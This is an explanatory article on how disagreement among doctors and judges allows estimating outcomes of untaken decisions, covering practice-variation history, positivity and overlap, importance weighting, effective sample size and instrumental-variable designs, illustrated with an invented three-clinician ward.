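# What differences between human decision-makers can teach an AI policy

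## What does a log of expert decisions record, and what does it leave out?

Hospitals, courts and welfare offices keep records of their cases, what a professional decided in each one, and usually how it turned out. Such a record is an expert log. Researchers have long used these logs to study how professionals work. Developers now also train AI systems on them, some to reproduce the experts' decisions and some to improve on them. To improve on the experts, a system must sometimes decide differently. To judge a different decision, its developers need to know what would have happened to the same person under that decision, which the log does not record.

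Without an experiment, much of what we can infer about the outcome of the option an expert didn't choose depends on experts disagreeing. Two doctors with comparable patients often make different decisions, and one doctor's patients then give some idea of how the other's might have fared. These differences are called practice variation. How much they help estimate the missing outcome depends on why the decisions differed, and a log is a poor guide to those reasons.

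### Two potential outcomes and one entry

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. When the choice is whether to treat, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of treatment on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes this difference, because the decision reveals only one of the two values. If a patient had an operation, no entry in the log can directly confirm or refute the claim that she would have recovered without it, because that claim is counterfactual, meaning it concerns a decision nobody took.

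The average of Y(1) − Y(0) across a group is easier to estimate than its value for one person. In a randomised trial, a coin toss or its equivalent decides who gets the treatment. Before treatment, the two groups therefore differ only by chance, so the difference between their later recovery rates estimates the average.

Each expert follows a policy, which is a rule for getting from what the expert knows about a case to a decision. The rule can be partly random, and the expert need not be able to write it down. Most logs pool the decisions of many experts, so an analyst sees a mixture of their policies. Researchers who train or test AI systems on logs call this mixture the behaviour policy, and it can differ from the policy of every expert in the log. If one doctor treats nine in ten patients of a certain kind, and another, who sees just as many of them, treats one in ten, the behaviour policy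 is to treat half of them.

The larger difficulty is hidden information, meaning facts that the expert saw and used but the log does not contain. A doctor notices that a patient is grey in the face, but the log has only an age, a blood pressure and a diagnosis code. Suppose the grey face leads the doctor to treat, and that grey-faced patients recover less often than others, treated or not. The treated patients will then look worse than the untreated ones even if the treatment works. This distortion, called confounding, arises whenever the reasons for a decision also affect the outcome. An analyst can correct for it by comparing patients who are alike in those respects, but only if the log contains the reasons.

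### A century of disagreement about tonsils

School doctors in and around London noticed practice variation before the term existed. When referrals for enlarged tonsils and adenoids rose in London's schools, the medical officer's report of the London County Council (1925) attributed only a quarter of the increase to a larger intake of young children. The rest reflected a change in either the children or the examining doctors' standards. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Acton* for 1932 reviewed earlier figures from neighbouring districts. The number of children judged to need a tonsillectomy, the surgical removal of the tonsils, varied most, and the medical officer suspected a "personal factor" in the inspectors.

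In 1938 the British physician J. Alison Glover published a paper on how tonsillectomy rates differed between areas. *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (Van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020) treats it as the foundation of research on regional variation in medical care. Between 1932 and 1936 the average rate in Glover's highest area was more than twelve times the rate in the lowest, among children who lived in similar neighbourhoods and had similar illnesses. Glover could explain this only by differences in medical opinion about when to operate.

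The American Child Health Association came close to testing that explanation in New York. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, a review of the surgical literature, reports that 61% of a group of 1,000 schoolchildren had already lost their tonsils by about age 11. School doctors then examined the other 390 in three rounds, after which only 65 had neither had the operation nor been advised to have it. If the rate was steady, doctors recommended surgery for about 45% of the children in each round, even when a colleague had just judged those children healthy. The children's throats are unlikely to have changed that much between visits.

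Systematic study resumed in the United States. Wennberg and Gittelsohn's *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (1973) reported wide differences in resources, use of services and spending among neighbouring communities in Vermont. According to Bronner and Goodman's *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* (2022), the pair grouped the state's towns into 13 areas by the hospital that residents used most. They found that admissions, operations and spending per head varied a great deal between areas, with no matching difference in need, and that death rates were no lower where spending was higher. They had expected a small, rural and rather uniform state to have too little care nearly everywhere. Wennberg and Gittelsohn took the pattern they found as a sign that doctors were unsure what worked.

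Follow-up work in Maine found such uncertainty in how doctors treated enlarged prostates. Some operated early to prevent trouble later. Others waited, and operated only to relieve symptoms and improve the patient's life. Each approach is a policy in the sense above, because a doctor applies it from one patient to the next. The Dartmouth Atlas grew out of these studies and has mapped medical care across 306 American regions since 1996.

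Variation in tonsil surgery rates has persisted despite better evidence. Van Munster's group reviewed 21 studies with data from 12 countries and found no sign that stricter criteria for surgery had narrowed the differences, although gaps of more than tenfold appeared only in the earliest publications. That last finding may depend on the size of the areas compared. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* found a tenfold gap within the Australian state of Victoria, where an earlier atlas with larger areas had found a fivefold one. Rates in small areas also vary more by chance, so part of any such gap does not reflect differences in practice.

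### Patients, places and doctors

A map of treatment rates doesn't show whether a region has sicker patients or doctors who treat more readily. In 2010, Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65, spent an average of $14,423 per enrollee in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2016) estimates how much of such gaps is due to patients by following people who moved. When someone moves from Miami to Minneapolis, their use of care should drop immediately to the Minneapolis level if doctors cause the gap, but stay the same if people in Miami are sicker or want more care.

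In a 20% sample of Medicare patients from 1998 to 2008, movers' use of care jumped in the year of the move by about half the difference between the two places, with little drift before or after. In the model, the logarithm of a patient's yearly use is the sum of a term for the patient and a term for the place, with adjustments for calendar year, age and time since the move. The model attributes 47% of the difference between high-use and low-use areas to patients and the rest to place. The patients' share was larger for preventive care and emergency visits, where people decide much for themselves, and smaller for scans, tests and hospital stays. The method allows movers to differ from people who stay put, even in how their use of care changes over time. The estimates would be biased only if those changes depended on where people move from and to, for instance if people whose health was about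 to decline tended to choose Miami.

The effect of place includes more than doctors, so *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization* (Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) tracks both doctors and patients who moved between regions. When a doctor moved, the care that the doctor's patients received per encounter shifted only about 40% of the way towards the new region's average, so doctors carried much of their style with them. The paper estimates that doctors account for at least a third of the difference between high-use and low-use regions, patients for about half, and the practice environment (hospital capacity, ownership, local norms and so on) for less than 15%. Some of the doctors' share comes from the mix of specialties, but three-fifths comes from differences in style within a specialty. Cardiology is an exception, where the individual doctor explains little and the environment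 explains more, perhaps because so much of the work depends on having the right equipment in the building.

Finkelstein and her co-authors also faced a problem that affects anyone who trains a model on such records. Doctors who order more tests find more illnesses, so a patient in a high-intensity area is more likely to have a given illness recorded. The log's description of a case therefore depends partly on the expert who handled it. An analyst who matches patients on recorded diagnoses may be pairing a fairly healthy person from Miami with a sicker one from Minneapolis.

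### Why two decisions differ

Suppose two patients have identical entries in a log, but only one received a certain treatment. One patient may have been sicker in a way the doctor could see but nobody wrote down. Or their doctors may differ in how readily they treat, a lasting tendency that Badinski and colleagues observed in doctors who moved between regions. The difference may also be passing noise. The same doctor might have decided differently about the same patient on another afternoon, because of a long shift, a misread chart, or because the choice was close.

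Health policy usually divides this variation differently. *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, a study of varicose-vein treatment in the Netherlands, contrasts warranted variation, which follows patients' needs, with unwarranted variation, which may indicate unmet need or misuse of resources. Unwarranted variation is a fault for a health service to correct, but it is the useful part for someone trying to learn about the decision not taken. A trial works because a coin toss is unrelated to the patient's prospects. Differences between cases cannot substitute for the coin toss, because the severity that led the doctor to treat also affects recovery. A doctor's tendency to treat can, provided patients reach doctors without regard to that tendency or to their own condition. Noise can too, provided whatever caused it, such as a long shift, did not also worsen the rest of the patient's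 care.

The sources are hard to tell apart. Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, give each case a set of potential decisions, one for every doctor or judge who might have handled it. The log records only one of these. To measure a decision-maker's tendency, they subtract from each decision the average decision for cases with the same recorded features, then average the differences across that person's cases. The result is the causal tendency only if no unrecorded factor influences both who gets the case and what they decide. This condition can fail, in their example, in a court where some judges hear felonies and others misdemeanours. If the log omits the type of charge, differences between their cases will look like differences between the judges. There may also be little data on each decision-maker.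 One of their medical datasets has more than 400 doctors with fewer than nine patients each on average, so they look for kinds of patients on whom doctors disagree instead of fitting a separate model to every doctor.

Noise is even harder to identify from a log. The New York children saw several doctors in turn, but an ordinary log contains each case only once. When a doctor treats one of two patients with identical records but not the other, an analyst cannot tell from the log whether the doctor was inconsistent or saw something that the records leave out. If the doctor did see something, an analyst who assumes noise will mistake a confounded comparison for a randomized experiment.

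### Three clinicians and 300 patients

A hypothetical ward illustrates the danger. Three clinicians, A, B and C, each see 100 patients, on a rota unrelated to who falls ill. All 300 records look alike, but the patients differ in how badly they need treatment. The clinicians can see this at the bedside and agree on how to rank the patients by need, but they disagree about how great the need must be to justify treatment. A treats the 20 patients with the greatest need, B the top 50 and C the top 80. To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose the three groups of patients have the same make-up.

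**Hidden from the log, and known here only because the ward is invented:**

| Patients in each hundred, by need | Who treats them | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | A, B and C | 60% | 20% |
| Next 30 | B and C | 70% | 50% |
| Next 30 | C | 80% | 80% |
| Last 20 | nobody | 80% | 90% |

**Visible in the log:**

| Clinician | Treated | Recovered among treated | Untreated | Recovered among untreated |
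|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 57 (71%) |
| B | 50 | 33 (66%) | 50 | 42 (84%) |
| C | 80 | 57 (71%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| All | 150 | 102 (68%) | 150 | 117 (78%) |

The behaviour policy on this ward treats half of all patients. Lim and colleagues' measure puts A's tendency 30 points below the average, B's at the average, and C's 30 points above it.

Someone with only the log would see 68% recovery among the treated and 78% among the untreated, and might well conclude that the treatment does harm. But according to the hidden table, 12 + 21 + 24 + 16 = 73 patients in each hundred would recover if everyone were treated, and 4 + 15 + 24 + 18 = 61 would recover if no one were. Treating everyone would therefore raise the recovery rate by 12 percentage points, even though the treated patients in the pooled log have a recovery rate 10 points lower than the untreated.

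The error comes from who got treated. Without treatment, the 150 treated patients would have had a recovery rate of only 44%, a number that appears nowhere in the log. The observed gap splits into two parts:

68 − 78 = (68 − 44) + (44 − 78) = 24 − 34 = −10.

Treatment raised the recovery rate of those 150 patients by 24 points, but they still recovered less often than the others because their rate without treatment would have been 34 points lower. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) discusses this kind of difference as selection bias. Treating the other 150 patients would have had no effect on average, because six more would have recovered in the second group and six fewer in the last. The average effect across all 300 patients is therefore 12 points, halfway between 24 and zero.

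Adding ten thousand patients on the same rota would make the estimated gap of minus 10 more precise but would not correct it. An AI system that predicted recovery from this log and recommended the option with the better prediction would advise against treating anybody. If the ward followed this advice, recovery would fall from 73%, the three clinicians' combined rate, to 61%. Treating everyone would also give 73%, by coincidence.

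Comparing patients of the same clinician doesn't help either. Untreated patients do better than treated ones by 11 points among A's patients, 18 among B's and 19 among C's. Within each clinician's hundred patients, only need separates the treated from the untreated, so these comparisons reflect only differences between cases.

Between clinicians, however, treatment differed for reasons unrelated to the patients. The rota gave A and C interchangeable patients, but C treated 60 more of every hundred. A patient in the second group was treated if they saw B but not if they saw A. Economists call a source of variation like the rota an instrument. On this ward, it affects treatment for only the middle 60 patients in each hundred, because every clinician treats the 20 neediest and none treats the 20 least needy. Positivity, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each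 decision, therefore fails for the other 40.

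## Why can a new policy be judged only where experts differ?

The hypothetical ward's log left out how badly each patient needed treatment. Suppose a log includes this and everything else that affects both the decision and the outcome. An analyst can then avoid confounding by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same record. Even under this generous assumption, the comparison is possible only if the experts sometimes decided differently about patients with the same record.

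When the records are complete, differences between experts' choices in the same situation can reflect only the experts' tendencies or passing noise. Where every expert always makes the same choice, the log contains no outcomes under the other choice, so the log alone is not enough to judge a policy that would make it.

### Reweighting the log

Let x be everything on a patient's record, a a decision, and b(a | x) the probability that a patient with record x receives decision a under the behaviour policy. Positivity, also called overlap, is a condition on b. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) states it for a comparison between treating everyone and treating no one: for every x that occurs in the population, the probabilities of treatment and of no treatment must both be at least some fixed number ε greater than zero. To judge a single policy π, an analyst needs b to be positive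 only for the decisions π might lead to. An analyst can therefore judge a policy of never treating the healthiest patients without any examples of those patients being treated.

The value of π is the average outcome if everyone followed it:

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) E[Y(a) | x].

Here p(x) is the share of patients with record x, π(a | x) is the probability of decision a under the new policy, and E[Y(a) | x] is the average potential outcome under that decision. Because the log contains all the relevant reasons, the patients with record x who received a are a fair sample of everyone with record x. Their average outcome, E[Y | a, x], can therefore replace E[Y(a) | x]. Multiplying and dividing by b(a | x) gives

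V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ b(a | x) × [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] × E[Y | a, x].

The product p(x) b(a | x) is how often that record and that decision occur together in the log. The sum is therefore an average over the log, with each patient's outcome weighted by w = π(a | x) / b(a | x). To estimate it, an analyst adds up w × Y for all n patients and divides by n. This method, called importance weighting, is the basis for much of off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from data produced by another policy.

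With need on record, the log of the ward's 300 patients contains the following:

| Patients in each hundred, by need | Patients in the log | Treated | Recovered among treated | Weight of a treated patient if the policy is to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 1 |
| Next 30 | 90 | 60 | 42 | 1.5 |
| Next 30 | 90 | 30 | 24 | 3 |
| Last 20 | 60 | 0 | none | undefined |

One possible policy is to treat the 80 neediest patients in each hundred. The treated patients contribute 36 + 63 + 72 = 171 weighted recoveries, and the last group, left untreated, contributes the 54 who recovered without treatment. The estimated recovery rate is therefore 225 out of 300, or 75%. This estimate is right, because clinician C follows this policy and 75 of C's 100 patients recovered.

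The formula fails for the policy of treating everyone, because that policy treats the last group, where b is zero, and the weight requires dividing by zero. A computer would report no error, because no treated patient in the log has that weight. The 60 untreated patients get a weight of zero, and the estimate is 171 out of 300, or 57%, when the true figure is 73%. Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. That sum is 240, so they would get 71%, which is correct for the neediest 80 in each hundred but leaves out the other 20.

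### Ten patients standing in for a hundred

Positivity can also hold only barely. Suppose clinicians treat 10 of 100 patients with the same record. The estimate for "treat everyone" then gives each of those 10 a weight of 10 and the other 90 a weight of zero. If seven of the 10 recover, the estimate is 70%, and one more recovery would raise it to 80%. Its standard error is about 14 percentage points, compared with less than 5 if all 100 had been treated.

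The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of patients. The usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Ten weights of 10 and ninety of zero give an effective sample size of 100² / 1,000 = 10. A policy closer to current practice reduces it much less. If the new policy treated each of these patients with probability 0.2, double the present rate, the treated would each have a weight of 2, the untreated a weight of 8/9, and the effective sample size would be 90.

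Analysts can calculate this number before they look at any outcomes. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark of rules that give a fixed number of places to the highest-scoring cases, supports using it to rank policies in advance by how much to distrust their estimates. But the number measures noise and can miss a complete absence of data. For "treat everyone" on the ward, it is 124 out of 300, which looks adequate even though 60 patients have no treated counterpart. The average weight is a better clue there. It should be close to 1 when positivity holds, but on the ward it is 0.8.

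### Long sequences of decisions

Many decisions come in series. A doctor in intensive care adjusts drugs and fluids every few hours, but learns only at the end whether the patient survived. The weight of a patient's whole history is the product of the weights at each step. If the new policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same decision for a given record, the product is zero whenever the doctor's decision differed from the policy's at even one step.

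Suppose a deterministic policy agrees with the clinician with probability 0.7 at each of 15 steps, independently. It matches a patient's whole history with probability 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%, so about 47 of 10,000 patients would count toward its evaluation. If the probability of agreement were 0.9 at each step, about 2,060 would count.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found a loss of this kind in the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy had to choose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for choosing sequences of decisions that maximise a long-run reward, to learn a policy from four-fifths of the patients,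 and tested it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of these were treated as the policy would have treated them throughout. Even a policy of always doing what clinicians most often did for patients in the same condition matched only 167.

The 25 matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods against 13 for the whole group, because a shorter stay involves fewer decisions on which the policy and the clinicians could differ. Under one weighted estimate, a policy of never giving either treatment even looked better than all the others. The only patients whose histories matched this policy were those whom clinicians had never given either treatment, and they were at low risk to begin with. As with the 71% on the ward, the mistake is to treat an average over patients with matching decisions as an average over all patients.

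Analysts can reduce the noise by fitting a model that predicts outcomes, including for decisions nobody made, but the model's errors carry over into the estimate. In the same study, the scale ran from minus 100 for death to plus 100 for survival, with a discount for time. The clinicians' results came to about 30. The fitted model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, although a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50 for stays of average length. Learned policies in the study also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so without examples of such patients going untreated, an algorithm can rate a rarely tried option as better.

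Newer policies also have small effective sample sizes. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee et al. (2026) evaluated language-model policies on 500 patients, and their main policy had an effective sample size of 1.9. They treat this number as a sign of a general difficulty rather than a judgment on their own estimate, which also draws on a fitted model. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of about 94 out of 44,894 patients for a policy learned from a stroke registry.

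The same problem arises outside medicine, with language models. Developers sometimes have a model write N answers to a question and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses stored answers to estimate how well this works. On a set of school mathematics problems, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 questions at N = 1, the model's ordinary behaviour, to about 25 at N = 256. It fell because choosing from more answers moves the resulting policy further from the one that produced the stored answers.

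### Never done, or missing from the sample

When a log contains no example of a treatment being given to some kind of patient, the reason matters. Doctors may withhold the treatment from such patients on principle. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs, for which patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally ineligible. Or doctors may occasionally give such patients the treatment, but the sample happens to include none of those cases.

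Zivich and his co-authors call a gap on principle a deterministic violation of positivity, and a gap by chance a stochastic one. A deterministic violation is a problem of identification, because even unlimited records from the same hospitals would not fill the gap. More records may solve a stochastic violation, which is a problem of estimation, but perhaps not quickly, especially if the records include continuous measurements such as weight, because hardly any two patients then have exactly the same record.

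The data usually can't show which kind of gap an analyst is facing. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, 15 people share a combination of two features, and all 15 received the treatment. Perhaps nobody with that combination can go untreated, or perhaps each has a 1% chance of going untreated, in which case a sample of 15 would contain no untreated person about 86% of the time. Only knowledge of how the decisions were made can distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to ask the clinicians.

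For a deterministic policy, at least finding the gaps is simple. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) checks whether clinicians had ever discharged a patient from intensive care in each state where the policy calls for it.

A statistical model can fill a gap in the data using information from similar patients. If no 55-year-old in the sample got the drug, a model can estimate a 55-year-old's chance of getting it from people of 50 and 60. This helps with gaps that arise by chance, but the estimate then depends partly on the model's assumptions. Zivich and colleagues show this with a random forest, a flexible method that estimates probabilities by averaging over small groups of similar people. When they required at least ten people in each group, the forest gave sensible probabilities for the 15 people above. With the same data and a minimum of five, it could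 estimate their chance of going untreated as zero, which again led to division by zero.

A gap can be useful when the principle behind it is a numerical cut-off. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes a study of when to start antiretroviral drugs in people with HIV, under a rule that they should start once their count of a certain white blood cell falls below 200. If everyone obeys such a rule, treated and untreated patients never have the same count, so there is no overlap. But patients just below 200 should be nearly identical to those just above it, so if average outcomes under each option change smoothly with the count, a sudden jump in outcomes at 200 reveals the effect of treatment there. This method, called regression discontinuity, is a narrow exception to the need for disagreement, because it gives the effect only for patients at the cut-off, not for a patient with a count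 of 50 or 800.

### Recording more makes overlap harder

Recording more about each patient makes the assumption of a complete log more believable, because it leaves fewer possible hidden reasons for the expert's decision. But D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that each extra feature also makes the decision easier to predict. Once the record predicts a decision perfectly, no overlap remains.

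Their results concern strict overlap, the requirement that every patient's probability of treatment lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Many modern estimators need this for their guarantees of precision. Suppose there are p features, and half of the patients receive treatment. Strict overlap then implies that the difference between the treated and untreated means, averaged over all the features, is at most

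√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) × √(λ/p),

where λ measures how strongly the features vary together. (Technically, it is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix within one of the two groups.) If the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, λ is 1. With η = 0.1, the average difference can then be at most 0.27 standard deviations for 100 features, and 0.027 for 10,000. As features multiply, the limit goes to zero. The treated and untreated groups must become almost identical on average, as they would be in a randomised trial, although doctors choose whom to treat precisely because patients differ.

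This is because small differences between treated and untreated patients add up. If treated patients are slightly older, slightly more feverish and slightly more anaemic, no single difference identifies who got treatment, but thousands of such differences together nearly do. The theorem is about the population, so collecting data on more patients doesn't help.

However, if the features are highly correlated, λ grows along with p and the limit need not shrink. Features in hospital records may often be correlated in this way, since one illness can affect dozens of measurements. Overlap can also survive if the decision depends on only a few features. If the outcome depends on the record only through a simple summary, such as a severity score, overlap in that summary is enough, but the analyst has to know or learn what the summary is.

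D'Amour and his co-authors also show that, under strict overlap, no model can predict experts' decisions correctly more than a fraction 1 − η of the time. Anyone who trains such a model can check its accuracy against this limit. If a model predicts 98% of treatment decisions correctly, then at most 20% of patients can have a probability of treatment between 0.1 and 0.9. Records of decisions that are easy to predict therefore offer little evidence about the alternatives.

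Analysts need to take particular care with the feature that records who made the decision. On the ward, need and the clinician's name together determine treatment completely. Adjusting for both would leave no overlap, while adjusting for need alone leaves plenty among the middle 60 patients in each hundred. D'Amour and colleagues point out that statisticians already advise leaving out features that affect the decision but have no other connection to the outcome. The clinician's name is such a feature if the rota is unrelated to the patients and the clinicians differ only in whom they choose to treat. Adjusting for it removes the disagreement that makes the comparison possible.

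### Settling for a nearby question

Where overlap is poor, an analyst can change the question to one that can be answered from the log. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe the available responses as trading some closeness to the original question for something that can be identified from the data. This is reasonable as long as readers know the question has changed.

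Trimming changes the population whose treatment effect is estimated, because the analyst drops patients whose probability of treatment is too close to zero or one. On the ward, this means dropping the neediest 20 and the least needy 20 of every 100 patients. The average effect of treatment is 10 percentage points among the remaining 60, compared with 12 among all patients. The gap could have been far larger, and the analyst could not have detected it from the trimmed log. With many features, an analyst may have to discard most of the sample.

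A larger sample makes it worse to confuse the effect for the trimmed population with the effect for the original one. In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) simulated data with poor overlap and built 95% confidence intervals after trimming. The intervals contained the effect for the trimmed population between 91% and 97% of the time. They contained the effect for the original population 37% of the time with 500 observations and 5% of the time with 5,000, because the larger sample narrowed them around the trimmed population's effect.

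When decisions are made in sequence, trimming the data at the start may not be enough. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) restricted its data to people who had more than a 1% chance of receiving each treatment at the start. Overlap improved for predictions one year ahead, but most of the overlap problem remained at five years, because by then many more people had departed from the treatment plan under study.

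Another response is to keep everyone in the analysis and evaluate a smaller change to current practice. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude that evaluation from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) lets the analyst control the size of the change by building policies from the k decisions that clinicians most often make for similar patients. Raising k brings the policy closer to current practice, which improves overlap and makes the estimate less variable. At the highest k, the policy is the same as current practice.

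Modified treatment policies apply the idea to doses and other quantities. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is hard even to imagine an intervention that would make everybody exercise for exactly 30 minutes. A modified treatment policy starts from what each person would have received anyway and shifts it, for instance by cutting every dose by a tenth. Positivity then requires only that the shifted dose occurs among people with the same record. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) lists applications including delays in starting treatment, limits on resources and poor overlap.

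A similar shift is possible for yes-or-no treatments, where the policy might double each patient's odds of treatment. If a patient's present probability of treatment is zero, it stays at zero, so the analyst never needs an outcome that is missing from the log. But the analyst is now estimating what would happen if clinicians treated somewhat more readily in the cases where they already vary, and a hospital can't use that estimate to decide whether to treat the patients whom nobody treats now.

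With partial identification, we can still evaluate the original policy on the original population, but the data and assumptions give only bounds on the result instead of a single number. If everyone on the ward got treatment, 57 of the neediest 80 in every 100 patients would recover. Nobody knows how many of the other 20 would recover, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 57% to 77%. The current rate is 73%, so the range doesn't settle whether treating everyone would be an improvement.

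To narrow such ranges, Koo and colleagues assume that average outcomes can't change too abruptly. They mark out a region where the data are plentiful. When a modified treatment policy produces a combination of exposures and features outside that region, they take the estimated outcome at a nearby point inside it and allow the true value to differ by at most L times the distance between the two points. A larger L is a weaker assumption and gives a wider range.

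They applied the method to 259 women in California's Salinas Valley to test whether less exposure to farm pesticides would lower the risk of high blood pressure. The data cover seven classes of pesticide, five of which tend to rise and fall together. When all seven were hypothetically cut by up to 20% at once, at least 97% of the resulting combinations stayed inside the well-supported region. The bounds agreed with a standard analysis that assumes positivity, and neither showed a clear effect.

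The results were different when only one class, the neonicotinoids, was cut. A quarter of the combinations fell outside the region at a 5% cut, and nearly half did at 20%, because few women have little exposure to neonicotinoids but a lot to the related classes. The standard analysis found a lower risk for every cut of 8% or more. But with L set to allow a difference of 15 percentage points in risk per standard deviation of distance, the bounds included no effect for every cut of 12% or more. The data can suggest a value for L but can't confirm that it is large enough, and the analysis adjusted for only age and education, so hidden reasons may distort both sets of results. Still, the disagreement between the two analyses shows that the standard one's finding for the larger cuts depended on predictions about combinations of exposure that hardly any of the women had.

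## When are differences between experts as good as an experiment?

When experts act on information that nobody records, comparing patients with the same record doesn't remove the confounding. But on the hypothetical ward, a rota assigned patients to clinicians A, B and C regardless of need. An analyst can therefore estimate an effect of treatment by comparing patients grouped by clinician instead of by treatment, without knowing what the clinicians saw at the bedside.

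Courts often assign cases to judges by something like a rota. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey studied judges who received their cases at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie cite this early finding in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (2025) and count at least 136 later studies that use differences between decision-makers to estimate the effects of their decisions.

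### Three conditions

In these studies, the decision-maker is an instrument, something that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024), a guide for medical researchers, divides this definition into the conditions of relevance, independence and exclusion.

Relevance means that the instrument is associated with the decision. This requires that some doctors prescribe a drug more readily than others, for example, or that judges have some discretion, because if a formula settled every bail decision, it would make no difference who presided. An analyst can check relevance in the log.

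Independence means that the analyst has controlled for every common cause of the instrument and the outcome. For example, doctors who prescribe readily must not have sicker patients than other doctors do. If the analyst compares patients within age groups, this only has to be true within each group. In a court, assigning cases to judges by lottery or rotation can achieve independence. Independence fails if some judges specialise in certain crimes or sit only at certain times, unless the analyst compares only judges who could have heard the same case.

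Exclusion means the instrument affects the outcome only through the decision under study. A patient who gets a given treatment must do equally well whichever doctor prescribes it. Exclusion fails if doctors who favour a drug also follow up their patients more closely. It also fails if bail judges who release more defendants appoint defence lawyers more often, and the lawyers affect the verdict.

The coin toss in a double-blind drug trial meets all three conditions, as Hernán and Robins (2006) explain in *Instruments for Causal Inference*. It changes who takes the drug, it is random, and because neither patients nor doctors know the result, it can't affect recovery except through the drug. A rota assigns cases to decision-makers much as the coin toss assigns patients to treatments, but it doesn't blind anyone, so even in a court that assigns cases by lottery, the analyst has to argue for exclusion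 separately.

### Six more recoveries from thirty more treatments

The usual estimate is a ratio. Let D be 1 if a patient gets treatment and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the outcome. Suppose for the moment that treatment has the same effect, β, on everyone. Each patient's outcome is then Y(0) + βD, and the average outcome among B's patients is

E[Y | B] = E[Y(0) | B] + β × P(D = 1 | B).

The same equation holds for A. If independence and exclusion hold, the average of Y(0) is the same for both clinicians' patients. Subtracting A's equation from B's removes it, along with every hidden fact that contributed to it, and leaves

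β = (E[Y | B] − E[Y | A]) / (P(D = 1 | B) − P(D = 1 | A)).

Relevance ensures that the denominator isn't zero.

On the ward, A treats 20 of every 100 patients and 69 recover. B treats 50 and 75 recover. The 30 extra treatments bring six extra recoveries, so the estimated effect is 6/30, or 20 percentage points. This matches the ward's hidden table, where the 30 patients treated by B but not by A have a 70% chance of recovery with treatment and a 50% chance without it. C treats 30 more patients than B but no more recover, so the estimated effect is zero, which is also correct for those 30 patients.

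The effect of treatment evidently varies on the ward, so the derivation's assumption of a constant β is false there. The ratio still gives the correct average effect for the patients on whom two clinicians disagree, because B would also treat everyone A treats, and C would also treat everyone B treats. Hernán and Robins point out that without some assumption of this kind, the three conditions give only a range for the average effect in the population.

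The ratio also goes beyond what the rota alone can establish. Showing that B's patients had six more recoveries per hundred than they would have had under A requires only random assignment, whatever B did to cause them. That is enough for a hospital deciding whether to send more patients to B. An analyst who wants to credit those recoveries to the treatment needs exclusion as well, and so does a developer whose AI system would copy B's treatment decisions but none of B's other habits.

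Suppose B also checks on patients more often at night, which leads to another three recoveries per hundred patients. B now has nine more recoveries per hundred than A. Patients still do better with B, but the ratio is now 9/30, or 30 percentage points, when the treatment's effect on these patients is 20. Dividing by 0.3 turns the three-point error into a ten-point error.

### Painkillers and stomach bleeding

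Few doctors get their patients from a rota as close to random as the ward's, so medical researchers often use doctors' habits as an instrument. Brookhart and Schneeweiss (2007), in *Preference-Based Instrumental Variable Methods for the Estimation of Treatment Effects*, call this a preference-based instrument. It can be based on the tendency of a single doctor, a hospital or a whole region.

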